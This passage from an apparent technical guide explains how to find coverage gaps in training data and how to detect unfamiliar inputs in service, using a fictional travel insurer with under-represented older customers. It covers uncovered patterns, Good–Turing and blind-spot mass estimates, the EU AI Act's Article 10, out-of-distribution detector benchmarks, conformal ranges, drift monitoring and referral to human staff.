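A person can check a table of 12 cells by eye, but not one with 10,000. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a way to list the gaps without printing every cell.

A pattern specifies the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, such as "over 65, cruise, any channel". Its coverage is the number of records that match it. A pattern is uncovered if:

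coverage of the pattern < τ

Here τ is a minimum that the engineers choose. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30, and a recommendation from survey research of 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup. Neither number guarantees that a model will learn enough about a group, because some groups vary much more than others.

With a minimum of 30, the insurer's table has six uncovered patterns. Four are the marked cells. The other two are "over 65, cruise", with 8 records, and "over 65, phone", with 16. Listing all six would be repetitive, because if only 8 older customers asked about cruises, each channel must have fewer than 30 of them. The method therefore reports only maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered but become covered if any one of their values is left open. The insurer has three:

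| Maximal uncovered pattern | Records |
|---|---|
| Over 65, cruise, any channel | 8 |
| Over 65, any product, phone | 16 |
| 18–40, cruise, phone | 12 |

One version of the search works from general patterns to specific ones. It starts with the pattern that leaves everything open, which matches all 10,000 records. It then counts the records that match each of the seven patterns with one value, such as "over 65" or "phone", and finds all seven covered. Among the 16 patterns with two values, it finds the first two in the table.

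The search can now skip every more specific version of those two patterns, because adding a condition never increases the number of matching records. That removes three of the 12 cells, and the search finds the last uncovered pattern among the other nine.

Skipping saves only three counts out of 36 here, but it matters much more with many attributes. When Asudeh and colleagues timed their methods on large datasets, the simple approach of counting every pattern never finished within the time limit. Someone who knows the business still has to review the results, since some patterns, such as pregnant men, are uncovered only because they are impossible.

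The researchers also applied the method to data on 6,889 people from COMPAS, a US system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. With a minimum of 10 people, every sex, age band, race and marital status was covered on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns. Nineteen of them combined only two values, such as Hispanic and widowed, a combination that matched two people in the data.

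To measure the effect of such a gap, the researchers trained a decision tree on those four attributes to predict whether someone had reoffended. Its overall accuracy was 76%. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, overall accuracy stayed at 76%, but the tree's predictions were correct for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in a test group. Accuracy for that group improved as the researchers put 20, 40, 60 and then 80 Hispanic women back into the training data.

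Removing other groups had different effects. Accuracy fell to 39% for women in the "other races" category, but only to 59% for men. The researchers suggest that the men's records were more like the rest of the data. Counting records can therefore show that a group is missing, but not how inaccurate the model will be for that group.

The results for Hispanic women are imprecise, because each of the 20 test cases changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. A score of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 27% to 73%. The improvement slowed at around 40 training examples, which the researchers compare with the 30-example rule of thumb, but a test this small can't establish what the minimum should be.

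### Why combinations multiply faster than data

The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of values for each attribute. Suppose the insurer records six age bands, four products, three channels, 20 destinations, five trip lengths and whether the customer has a medical condition:

6 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 5 × 2 = 14,400

To have 30 examples of each combination, the insurer would need at least 432,000 records, even if customers were spread evenly across the combinations. Adding one more yes-or-no question would double that to 864,000. Real customers cluster in a few common combinations, so even several million records would include very few examples of many others.

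It is more realistic to cover every pair of values, such as "over 65, Portugal" or "over 65, cruise", because the same six attributes have only 555 pairs. Gaps would remain among more specific combinations, but those usually affect fewer people.

Asudeh and colleagues found a similar result in 1,000 Airbnb listings described by 13 yes-or-no attributes, where a pattern needed at least 50 matching listings to count as covered. There were several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, but only one specified a single value and fewer than 40 specified two. A team could review all of these broadest gaps in an afternoon.

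### Testing each group separately

Counts describe only the training data, so engineers also need to measure the model's errors for each group. Jarvis's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes MIT research that tested models in a new setting, such as a second hospital. The model that performed best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new cases.

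The researchers found those cases by searching for examples where the usually better models did worse, so the cases don't necessarily match an age band or any other category a company records.

Small groups give uncertain results. Suppose the insurer tests its assistant on 30 enquiries from people over 65 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest error rate that the test leaves plausible, engineers set this chance to 5%:

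(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

If a system answers all 30 test cases correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a close estimate of this upper limit unless the test is very small.

| Cases tested, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

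The insurer has only 63 older customers in its file. If it holds back 60 of them for testing, it can show that the error rate is probably below 5%, but it has three left for training. It may have to collect more data on older customers to find out whether its training data covers them well enough.

When engineers test many groups, some will look bad by chance. If 100 groups of 30 customers all had a true error rate of 5%, about six groups would still have four or more errors, an apparent rate of at least 13%. Engineers should retest those groups on new cases before changing the model.

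The calculation also assumes that the 30 cases are a random sample of the group, which they are not if all 30 customers are between 66 and 70.

### Estimating how many combinations are still to come

Even a large file won't contain every combination that customers will eventually send. The Good–Turing estimate uses combinations that have appeared exactly once to estimate how often new ones will turn up:

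share of future enquiries with a new combination ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of enquiries so far and f₁ is the number of combinations seen once. If 30 combinations appear once among 1,000 enquiries, the estimate is 30/1,000, or 3%.

To see why this works, suppose one more enquiry arrives after the first n. It is new if its combination appears only once among all n + 1 enquiries. If the enquiries are independent draws from the same distribution, any of them is equally likely to have come last. The chance that the last one is new is therefore the expected number of combinations that appear once among the n + 1, divided by n + 1. For a large sample, dividing the number of combinations seen once so far by n gives almost the same result.

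The same argument works in symbols. A combination with probability p is absent from n enquiries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share of future enquiries with new combinations is:

sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ over all combinations

The combination appears exactly once with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all combinations and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

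sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all combinations

The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − p) in each term, and this factor is close to 1 for rare combinations.

The 3% is uncertain. Another 1,000 enquiries might easily contain 20 or 40 combinations seen once, so the insurer should read the estimate as roughly 2% to 4%. The estimate also doesn't identify the missing combinations, so the insurer can't use it to decide which customers to look for.

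### Blind-spot mass

A combination that has appeared once or twice is hardly better covered than one that has never appeared. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to every combination seen fewer than τ times:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all combinations x with N(x) < τ

P(x) is the probability of combination x in service, and N(x) is how often it appears in the sample. The blind-spot mass is the share of future cases that belong to thinly covered combinations. The four marked cells in the insurer's table contain 34 of the 10,000 enquiries, so if the insurer uses the table's shares as probabilities, the blind-spot mass at a threshold of 30 is 0.34%.

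Pal and colleagues use the measure to split a model's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered cases + B × accuracy on thinly covered cases

The equation they call a ceiling on accuracy limits accuracy only if the model does badly on thinly covered cases. Suppose the blind-spot mass, B, is 95% and the model gets 90% of all cases right. Even if it were perfect on the well-covered 5%, it would have to get at least 89% of the thinly covered cases right. A large blind-spot mass therefore doesn't prove that the model is inaccurate.

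The researchers tested the measure on two very different datasets. One contained 1,674 short stretches of motion data, called windows, from wearable devices worn while people walked, climbed stairs or fell. For this test, the researchers divided the windows finely by activity, tilt and intensity of movement. The other dataset contained 275 hospital admissions from a demonstration version of the MIMIC-IV database, divided by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. At a threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% in both.

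### What the 95% depends on

Pal and colleagues take the matching results as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine-learning systems. A simpler explanation is that they divided both datasets into very many small groups.

In the hospital data, 94.9% of the 275 admissions is 261, which leaves only 14 with a diagnosis code that occurred at least five times. Those 14 admissions can represent at most two codes. Hospitals treat many conditions, so it is not surprising that few codes occurred five times in 275 admissions. A much larger sample from the same hospital would give a much lower percentage.

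For the wearable devices, about 1,589 windows belonged to combinations seen no more than four times, so there must have been at least 398 such combinations, although the data covered only 12 activities. The paper gives window counts for five of those activities, ranging from 122 to 307. If the researchers had divided the data by activity alone, none of those five would have counted as thinly covered at a threshold of five. The paper doesn't specify how many levels of tilt and intensity they used instead.

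The effect of the divisions is easier to see in PAMAP2, a second wearable dataset. The researchers divided 1,533 windows from two people in three ways. The last column is calculated from the fact that a thinly covered combination can contain at most four windows.

| Divided by | Combinations | Highest possible blind-spot mass at a threshold of five |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 3.4% |
| Activity and tilt | 44 | 11.2% |
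| Activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 20.1% |

None of these divisions could produce a figure near 95%, whatever the recordings contained. Divisions fine enough to make every window unique would give 100%. A company could therefore get almost any figure it wanted by changing how finely it divides its customers. It should choose the divisions before measuring, for reasons such as a known difference in claims, and publish them with the result.

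The probabilities cause a separate problem. The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, but its results use "plug-in" probabilities, which are each combination's share of the sample:

estimated P(x) = N(x) / n

This formula gives a probability of zero to any combination that has never appeared. So at a threshold of one, where the measure should give the share of entirely new cases, the plug-in result is always 0%. For the insurer's 1,000 enquiries, in which 30 combinations appeared exactly once, Good–Turing gives 3%.

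A fuller version of Good–Turing corrects this. It estimates the total probability of all combinations seen r times as (r + 1) × fᵣ₊₁ / n, where fᵣ₊₁ is the number of combinations seen r + 1 times. Suppose 12 combinations appeared twice among the insurer's 1,000 enquiries. At a threshold of two, the two methods give:

plug-in: 30/1,000 = 3.0%

Good–Turing: 30/1,000 + (2 × 12)/1,000 = 5.4%

Using plug-in probabilities therefore underestimates the blind-spot mass. In the two headline results, both already at 94.9%, the error can be at most 5.1 percentage points. The choice of divisions affects those results far more.

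Both methods also assume independent cases. Neighbouring PAMAP2 windows overlap by half, and all of them come from two people, so the 1,533 windows contain much less information than data from 1,533 people would. The paper lists age band as a detail that a full description could include, but its tests don't use it.

Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each combination by how much harm an error would do. In their illustration, falls get a weight of 1.0 and stair climbing 0.6, so falls get higher priority for new data. The insurer could similarly give more weight to customers who would face large medical bills if the assistant misinformed them about their cover.

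### When the sample leaves people out

Good–Turing and blind-spot mass work only if the sample comes from real use. The insurer's original records, for example, contain nobody over 65. If every combination of age band, product and channel in those records appears at least twice, none appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of new combinations is 0%. But 4% of the insurer's enquiries come from people over 65, and every one of those enquiries has a combination that isn't in the records.

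The calculation is correct for the population in the file. It estimates how often a new combination would appear if the insurer kept drawing customers aged 18 to 65, so it can't reveal an age group that selection has removed entirely.

Pal and colleagues cite as an advantage of blind-spot mass that engineers can calculate it before release, without observing the system in use. This is true only if the training data already resemble a random sample of future use, which is often what the engineers need to find out.

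The other checks can also miss people over 65. The uncovered-pattern method reports "over 65" as a gap only if that band is on its list of possible values. If a program builds the list from the insurer's original file, the oldest band is 56–65 and the method misses the gap. Tests by age group also have no cases above 65 to use.

The insurer therefore needs a reference from outside the training data. In this constructed example, it compares the share of people over 65 in four places:

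| Source | Over 65 |
|---|---|
| Adults in the country, from a census | 20% |
| All enquiries, from a complete log | 4% |
| Fuller training file | 0.6% |
| Original training file | 0% |

The fuller file has 63 enquiries from people over 65 out of 10,000, compared with the 400 expected if it matched the log. The engineers can repeat this comparison for each product and channel, and investigate any large shortfall in the training file.

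The log matches real demand more closely, provided it records enquiries before anything filters them. If the website's form rejects ages above 65, a log that starts after the form has the same gap as the training data. A log of completed quotes also leaves out callers who gave up because the system didn't understand them.

A census includes people who never contacted the insurer, so it can reveal a group that the log misses. The difference between 20% and 4% is a reason to ask whether older people travel less, prefer another company or believe this one won't insure them. It isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the people missing from the log may not want travel insurance.

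### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of some systems to check for gaps in their data. Under Article 10, data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

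The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* also requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. They must consider the setting where the system will operate, including its location and how people behave there. They may combine several datasets to meet the standard. If a high-risk system doesn't involve training a model, these rules apply only to its test data.

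The article doesn't define "sufficiently" or set a minimum number of people per group. A table comparing counts with an outside reference would be useful evidence, but the law doesn't require one.

Most customer-service assistants fall outside these rules. *Annex III* of the Act lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and ranking emergency calls. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples on both sides of the line, based on draft guidelines:

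| High-risk | Not high-risk under this heading |
|---|---|
| Scoring a loan applicant's creditworthiness | Helping an applicant fill in a credit form |
| Assessing a life-insurance applicant by age and health | Managing health-insurance claims |
| Predicting a group's medical costs to set its premium | Handling complaints about insurance decisions |
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Only transcribing emergency calls |

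Whether Article 10 applies depends on a system's purpose. It doesn't apply to a chat assistant that only explains a credit form, but it does if the assistant also scores the applicant. Excluding transcription is harder to justify on grounds of harm, because a speech recogniser that mishears an elderly caller could also delay an ambulance.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines also treat software that estimates a customer's age from their face as outside the high-risk rules. Ordinary chatbots have to disclose that they are AI, but that duty doesn't concern their training data.

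Annex III lists life and health insurance but not travel insurance, so it probably doesn't cover the fictional insurer's quotes. But travel policies also pay medical bills abroad, and the Commission's examples don't make clear whether pricing that part counts as pricing health insurance.

The rules for systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

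Systems already on the market may be exempt from the duty for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system launched before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate terms apply to systems intended for public authorities. A private life insurer could therefore launch a pricing model in November 2027 that was trained on data with no older customers, and Article 10 would not apply until the insurer significantly changed the model's design.

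## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in service

Coverage counts made before release include only the attributes that someone thought to record. Once the travel insurer's assistant is in service, engineers can also check each enquiry as it arrives. For a single number such as age, they can check whether it falls within a written range. They can't write a range for a voice, a photograph or a sentence, so they use an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags any score beyond a threshold.

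### How the main detectors work

Most detectors use numbers that the trained model already calculates, without changing the model. The simplest flags an input when the model's highest softmax confidence falls below a cutoff. A cutoff of 60% would flag the 78-year-old woman's request for large-print documents, for which the insurer's older chat assistant had a top confidence of 52%. It would miss an unfamiliar message with a confidence of 90%, and a network's confidence can rise as inputs move away from the training data.

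An energy score uses the task scores before softmax turns them into percentages:

energy = −log(e^(score of task 1) + … + e^(score of task K))

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Lowering all four scores by 5 leaves the softmax confidence unchanged but raises the energy:

| Scores for the four tasks | Highest confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4 | 52% | −2.05 |
| −3.6, −4.4, −4.8, −5.4 | 52% | 2.95 |

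Energy helps detect unfamiliar inputs when they produce weak signals inside the network, as unfamiliar images and text often do, but not when the network's highest score keeps growing with distance from the training data. In a pricing network like that, a mistyped age of 780 would have lower energy than 78 and look more familiar.

Distance-based detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers it calculates just before the task scores. Engineers run the training examples through the network and record the average features for each task, called μ, and how the features vary around it, called Σ. For a new message with features z, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest task is:

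distance² = smallest value over all tasks of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the features vary independently, the squared distance is calculated by dividing each feature's difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 3. A message that differs from the average only by 3 units on the first feature has a squared distance of 9 and is unusual, while the same difference on the second feature gives a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary. Another common method measures the distance to the nearest few training examples instead of to the average.

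Density models detect unfamiliar inputs without using the classifier. Engineers train them to estimate how densely the training inputs are packed around any given point, and flag inputs where the density is low.

### True and false positives

Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold:

true-positive rate = unfamiliar inputs flagged / all unfamiliar inputs

false-positive rate = familiar inputs flagged / all familiar inputs

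A stricter threshold raises both rates, so researchers often report one with the other held fixed. They also report AUROC (also called ROC-AUC), which here measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Papers differ on which inputs count as "positive". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, as in the formulas above. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Anyone comparing two products needs to check which definition each vendor uses.

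### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 enquiries, of which 2% are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

unfamiliar enquiries flagged: 200 × 95% = 190

familiar enquiries flagged: 9,800 × 20% = 1,960

share of flags that are right: 190 / 2,150 = 8.8%

The detector raises 2,150 flags, and only about 9% of them are correct. Its true-positive rate is high, but familiar enquiries outnumber unfamiliar ones 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on familiar enquiries produces most of the flags.

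On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar enquiries, 83% of the same detector's flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the insurer would find about ten wrong flags for every right one. For at least half its flags to be right in service, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 1.9% of familiar enquiries while still catching 95% of unfamiliar ones.

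A wrong flag does little harm if the assistant responds by asking the customer to confirm a detail. But if an employee spends ten minutes on each of the 2,150 flags, the work takes 358 hours, including 327 hours on familiar enquiries.

### Benchmark results

Researchers test detectors mostly on photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 21 detectors on an image classifier with 1,000 categories. The table gives the result of the best detector on each of four collections of unfamiliar images. The last column applies those rates to the insurer's 10,000 enquiries, of which 200 are unfamiliar.

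| Unfamiliar images | Missed, with 5% of familiar images flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 29% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 25% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 17% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 13% |

Even a detector that missed almost nothing would be wrong in most of its flags, because 5% of 9,800 familiar enquiries is 490.

The researchers built Fi-ImageNet-1k from 655 mislabelled photographs in ImageNet's own test collection that belonged to none of its 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a tropical fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images had already got past human checkers, so they are harder than most of what a detector would meet. But an assistant is also most likely to mishandle a request that closely resembles a familiar one.

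The researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the scores, so the results are better than a company should expect in practice. A company has to choose a detector beforehand, and the best one differed between collections. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no method that was consistently best among the nearly 40 they tested.

Larger models helped only moderately. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best detector for a classifier with 26 million parameters missed 80.2% of the images, compared with 64.4% for a model with 6.7 billion.

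Giving the detector names for things outside the known categories helped more. This works with models that match pictures to words. If a picture fits one of the outside names better than any known category, it probably doesn't belong to a known category. Across eight such models, Rozumnyi and colleagues reduced the average miss rate from 77.8% to 58.6% by having a language model list close relatives of every category. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the rate fell to 13.8%. The models could therefore recognise most of these images as unfamiliar, but only when given the right names. The insurer could list requests it doesn't handle, such as pet insurance, but the list wouldn't help with a request that nobody anticipated.

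*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a paper on choosing such lists, also reports much better results for obviously different images. Its method had a false-positive rate of 60.9% on NINCO but 18.2% on pictures of textures.

These percentages don't carry over directly to customer enquiries. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that most detectors were developed and tuned on a few collections of natural images. The insurer would need to test a detector on messages from its own customers, including examples of unfamiliar ones.

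Such a test is easy to build wrongly. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test labelled memos as unfamiliar, but both the model's training data and the detector's reference examples included memos, so the test penalised the detector for correctly classing them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. To use its few customers over 65 as a test of unfamiliarity, the insurer must likewise remove them from both the training data and the detector's reference examples.

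### Density models and simple images

A density model estimates how common an input is, which could help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can rate them as more likely than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with Glow, a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gave pictures of house numbers fewer bits per dimension than new photographs of animals and vehicles, which means that it rated the house numbers as more likely.

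| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

The model, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the kind of photograph it had learned from. The gap was about one bit for each of the 3,072 values in a picture, or some 3,300 bits per picture. A detector that flagged low density would therefore pass the house numbers and flag animals first. Two other types of density model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers didn't rate the animals and vehicles as more likely.

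A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent features, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

log density = constant − ½ × (sum of the squared features)

For an ordinary input, the squared features add up to about 1,000, which lowers the log density by 500. An input with every feature at 0 has no such reduction, so its density is e⁵⁰⁰ times higher. Yet almost no real input has every feature at 0, just as almost no photograph is a uniform grey. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result for one version of Glow to a related cause, the combination of the two image sets' averages and variances with the shape of the model's density function.

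*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that generative models assigned the highest densities to simple images and the lowest to complex ones, so it corrected each density for the image's complexity. The corrected score detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best methods of the time, or better. The correction fixes this known fault, but only because complexity had been identified as the cause.

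### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any detector trained only on familiar inputs could reliably handle a whole range of possible unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of rules allows, whichever unfamiliar inputs turn up.

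"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't learnable without restrictions on the inputs. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the best threshold depends on how common each is in the overlap, and the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs from which to estimate this. Detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose a travel insurer's records include cruises of 16 and 18 days but none of 17. Cruises of 17 days may be familiar and missing by chance, or they may be a new product with different rules. The records are identical in both situations, so a detector trained on them will classify a 17-day cruise the same way in both and be wrong in one.

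Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic result by relaxing the definition of learnability. It lets the amount of training data needed depend on the population, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for every population. Detection then becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The detector accepts anything within that distance of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the data grow. Without a minimum distance or some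 other restriction, the negative result still holds.

A gap of this kind may exist between messages about travel and messages about mortgages, but not between ages, because a customer of 66 is only a year older than one of 65. If the insurer assumed a five-year gap, its detector would accept everyone up to 70, including customers whose claims its records don't cover.

### Do detectors measure the right thing?

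*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors built on a classifier fundamentally measure the wrong thing. Softmax and energy scores measure how sure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and feature distances measure how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

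Training also doesn't reward the classifier for learning features that would reveal a new category. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. Similarly, a classifier trained only to tell quotes from claims can ignore the words "large print".

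Familiar inputs can also look uncertain. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known categories, so a classifier should have low confidence in any single label. When the researchers tested how well confidence-based detectors could distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A message asking the insurer to cancel one trip and claim for another would cause the same problem, although both requests are routine.

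In a test of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors missed more than nine in ten inputs from two unfamiliar collections while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. One of the unfamiliar collections has different sentences for the same task, so the model may still answer correctly on inputs from it that the detectors miss.

The paper also tests several common remedies:

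| Remedy | What Li and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Combine confidence and distance | Better on some collections, with no consistent gain |
| Train the model to be unsure about sample outliers | Better detection on most collections, but over 10% less accuracy on altered versions of familiar images |
| Add an "anything else" category | Worked for bottles and cans after training on cups, but not for hamsters and mice |
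| Measure disagreement between plausible models | Less useful as the familiar training data grew |
| Use a much larger model | Better, but some unfamiliar images still had features that overlapped with familiar ones |

The argument also applies to density models, even perfectly accurate ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect density model would flag both very low and very high values, and would have an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values would score 0.92, but an engineer would have to know where the unfamiliar inputs will be to choose that rule. If the insurer knows that its missing customers are older, checking for high ages will work better than a general test for unusual ones.

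Two other papers help show how far this criticism applies. Balachandran shows that a badly built test can produce a dramatic failure. But in correctly built tests, he also found that a classifier given examples of the unfamiliar inputs separated them far better than any detector without such examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data are often well separated. The miss rates of 1.2% on plants and 65% on images that closely resemble known categories are consistent with this.

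An imperfect measure of unfamiliarity can still be useful if the system makes more mistakes on the inputs it flags than on the rest, which a company can check on a sample of its own cases. Flagging unfamiliar inputs doesn't always help, though. If the woman of 78 only wants to change her postal address, even an ideal detector of unfamiliar customers would flag her for no benefit. Li and colleagues similarly point out that many users would rather have a model handle noisy images and images from other hospitals well than flag them.

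### Why conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal methods put a range around each prediction instead of flagging inputs. They base the range on the model's errors on examples held back from training. Suppose an insurer holds back 99 past customers and ranks the model's errors on them by size, from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is £10, the range for every new customer is the prediction plus or minus £10.

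If a new customer is interchangeable with the 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling in the first 95 places, and so within the range. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a bad model only makes the range wider.

The counting argument fails for a woman of 78 if all 99 customers were 65 or younger. The decision tree in the earlier pricing example predicts £64 for her, but her true expected cost is £92. The argument assumes that her error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, and an error of £28 is likely to fall near the end. The insurer would still quote her a range of £54 to £74, which is no wider than the range for a customer of 40 and so gives no warning that the prediction is less reliable for her.

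Adding some older customers to the held-back group doesn't fully solve this, because the guarantee is an average over everyone. If 4% of customers are over 65, the range could contain the right figure for 97% of younger customers and only 47% of older ones:

0.96 × 97% + 0.04 × 47% = 95%

The insurer can calculate a separate range for customers over 65, but it needs at least 19 of them in the held-back group to get a finite range at the 95% level. Those customers also have to resemble the ones who will call. If all 19 are aged 66 to 70, the guarantee doesn't extend to a 78-year-old.

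The same counting can set a detector's threshold. If the insurer flags a message only when its score would rank among the most unfamiliar 5% of the combined group, it will wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar messages on average. This limit doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any unfamiliar messages.

### Monitoring for drift

Detectors examine one enquiry at a time, while drift monitoring compares whole groups of enquiries. A common summary is the population stability index:

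index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

Many teams ignore population stability index values below 0.1. If the share of enquiries from people over 65 doubled from 4% to 8%, the index would be 0.03 when calculated for two age groups, over 65 and everyone else. A small group's share can therefore grow a lot without setting off an alarm, so engineers should also track it separately.

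To find gaps that have existed since launch, the insurer should compare each month's enquiries with the training file as well as with the previous month's enquiries. People over 65 made 0.6% of the enquiries in its fuller file, compared with 4% in service. The index is only 0.07, although the share of enquiries from older customers in the file is less than a sixth of what it should be.

Monitoring errors would be more direct than detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the insurer learns what a customer's claims cost only months after quoting a price. Until then, its staff can check a random sample of answers from each age group.

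### Who receives a referred case

A flag is useful only if someone can handle the case better than the model. The insurer should refer the 78-year-old woman to an underwriter who can set a price without the model, because a call-centre employee who types her age into the same pricing software will give her the same bad quote, only later. A flagged photograph in an age check may need only a second photograph in better light, or an identity document.

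Automatic routing can repeat the original mistake. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, separates two failures. A system may choose the wrong specialist because a request resembles a familiar one, or it may have no suitable specialist. The insurer can reduce the second risk by naming a person or team to receive requests that fit no category.

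The employee also needs to know what was unusual about the case, and a detector's score doesn't provide this. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that detectors could usually separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped so heavily that they were a poor guide to which kind each one was. A high score could similarly mean an old customer, a rare product or a garbled message.

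The insurer should therefore send the original information along with the flag. For a quote, that means the age the customer typed, before any code clipped or scaled it, her destination and the whole conversation. For a phone call, it means the recording as well as the transcript, since the error may be in the transcript. The customer then doesn't have to explain everything again. It may be better to withhold the model's quote until the underwriter has set a price, because seeing a figure of £64 could influence the decision.

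### Measuring the burden of referral

Referral protects customers from wrong answers but makes them wait, and the wait can fall almost entirely on one age group. In this hypothetical example, the insurer refers most enquiries from people over 65. Referral adds 40 minutes to the wait, and a quarter of those referred give up before they get an answer.

| | Aged 18–65 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 9,600 | 400 |
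| Referred | 480 (5%) | 360 (90%) |
| Average extra wait across the group | 2 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Gave up | 120 (1.3%) | 90 (22.5%) |

The average extra wait across all customers is only 3.4 minutes, which hides the burden on older customers unless the insurer reports these figures by age.

The insurer also has to weigh the delay against the errors that referral prevents. Suppose the assistant alone would answer half of the 400 older customers wrongly, and staff get 5% of their answers wrong. Referral would then reduce the number of older customers who get a wrong answer from 200 to about 34, 20 from the assistant and 14 from staff. But 90 would get no answer, and about half of those would have got a correct one immediately without referral.

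To find out how many referrals are unnecessary, the insurer can run the assistant on referred cases without showing its answers to customers, then compare them with the answers from staff. If the assistant is right about nearly all address changes and wrong about most quotes, the insurer can stop referring address changes. If quotes for older customers will always need a person, the insurer can let those customers contact the underwriters directly.

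## Closing a gap with data or model design

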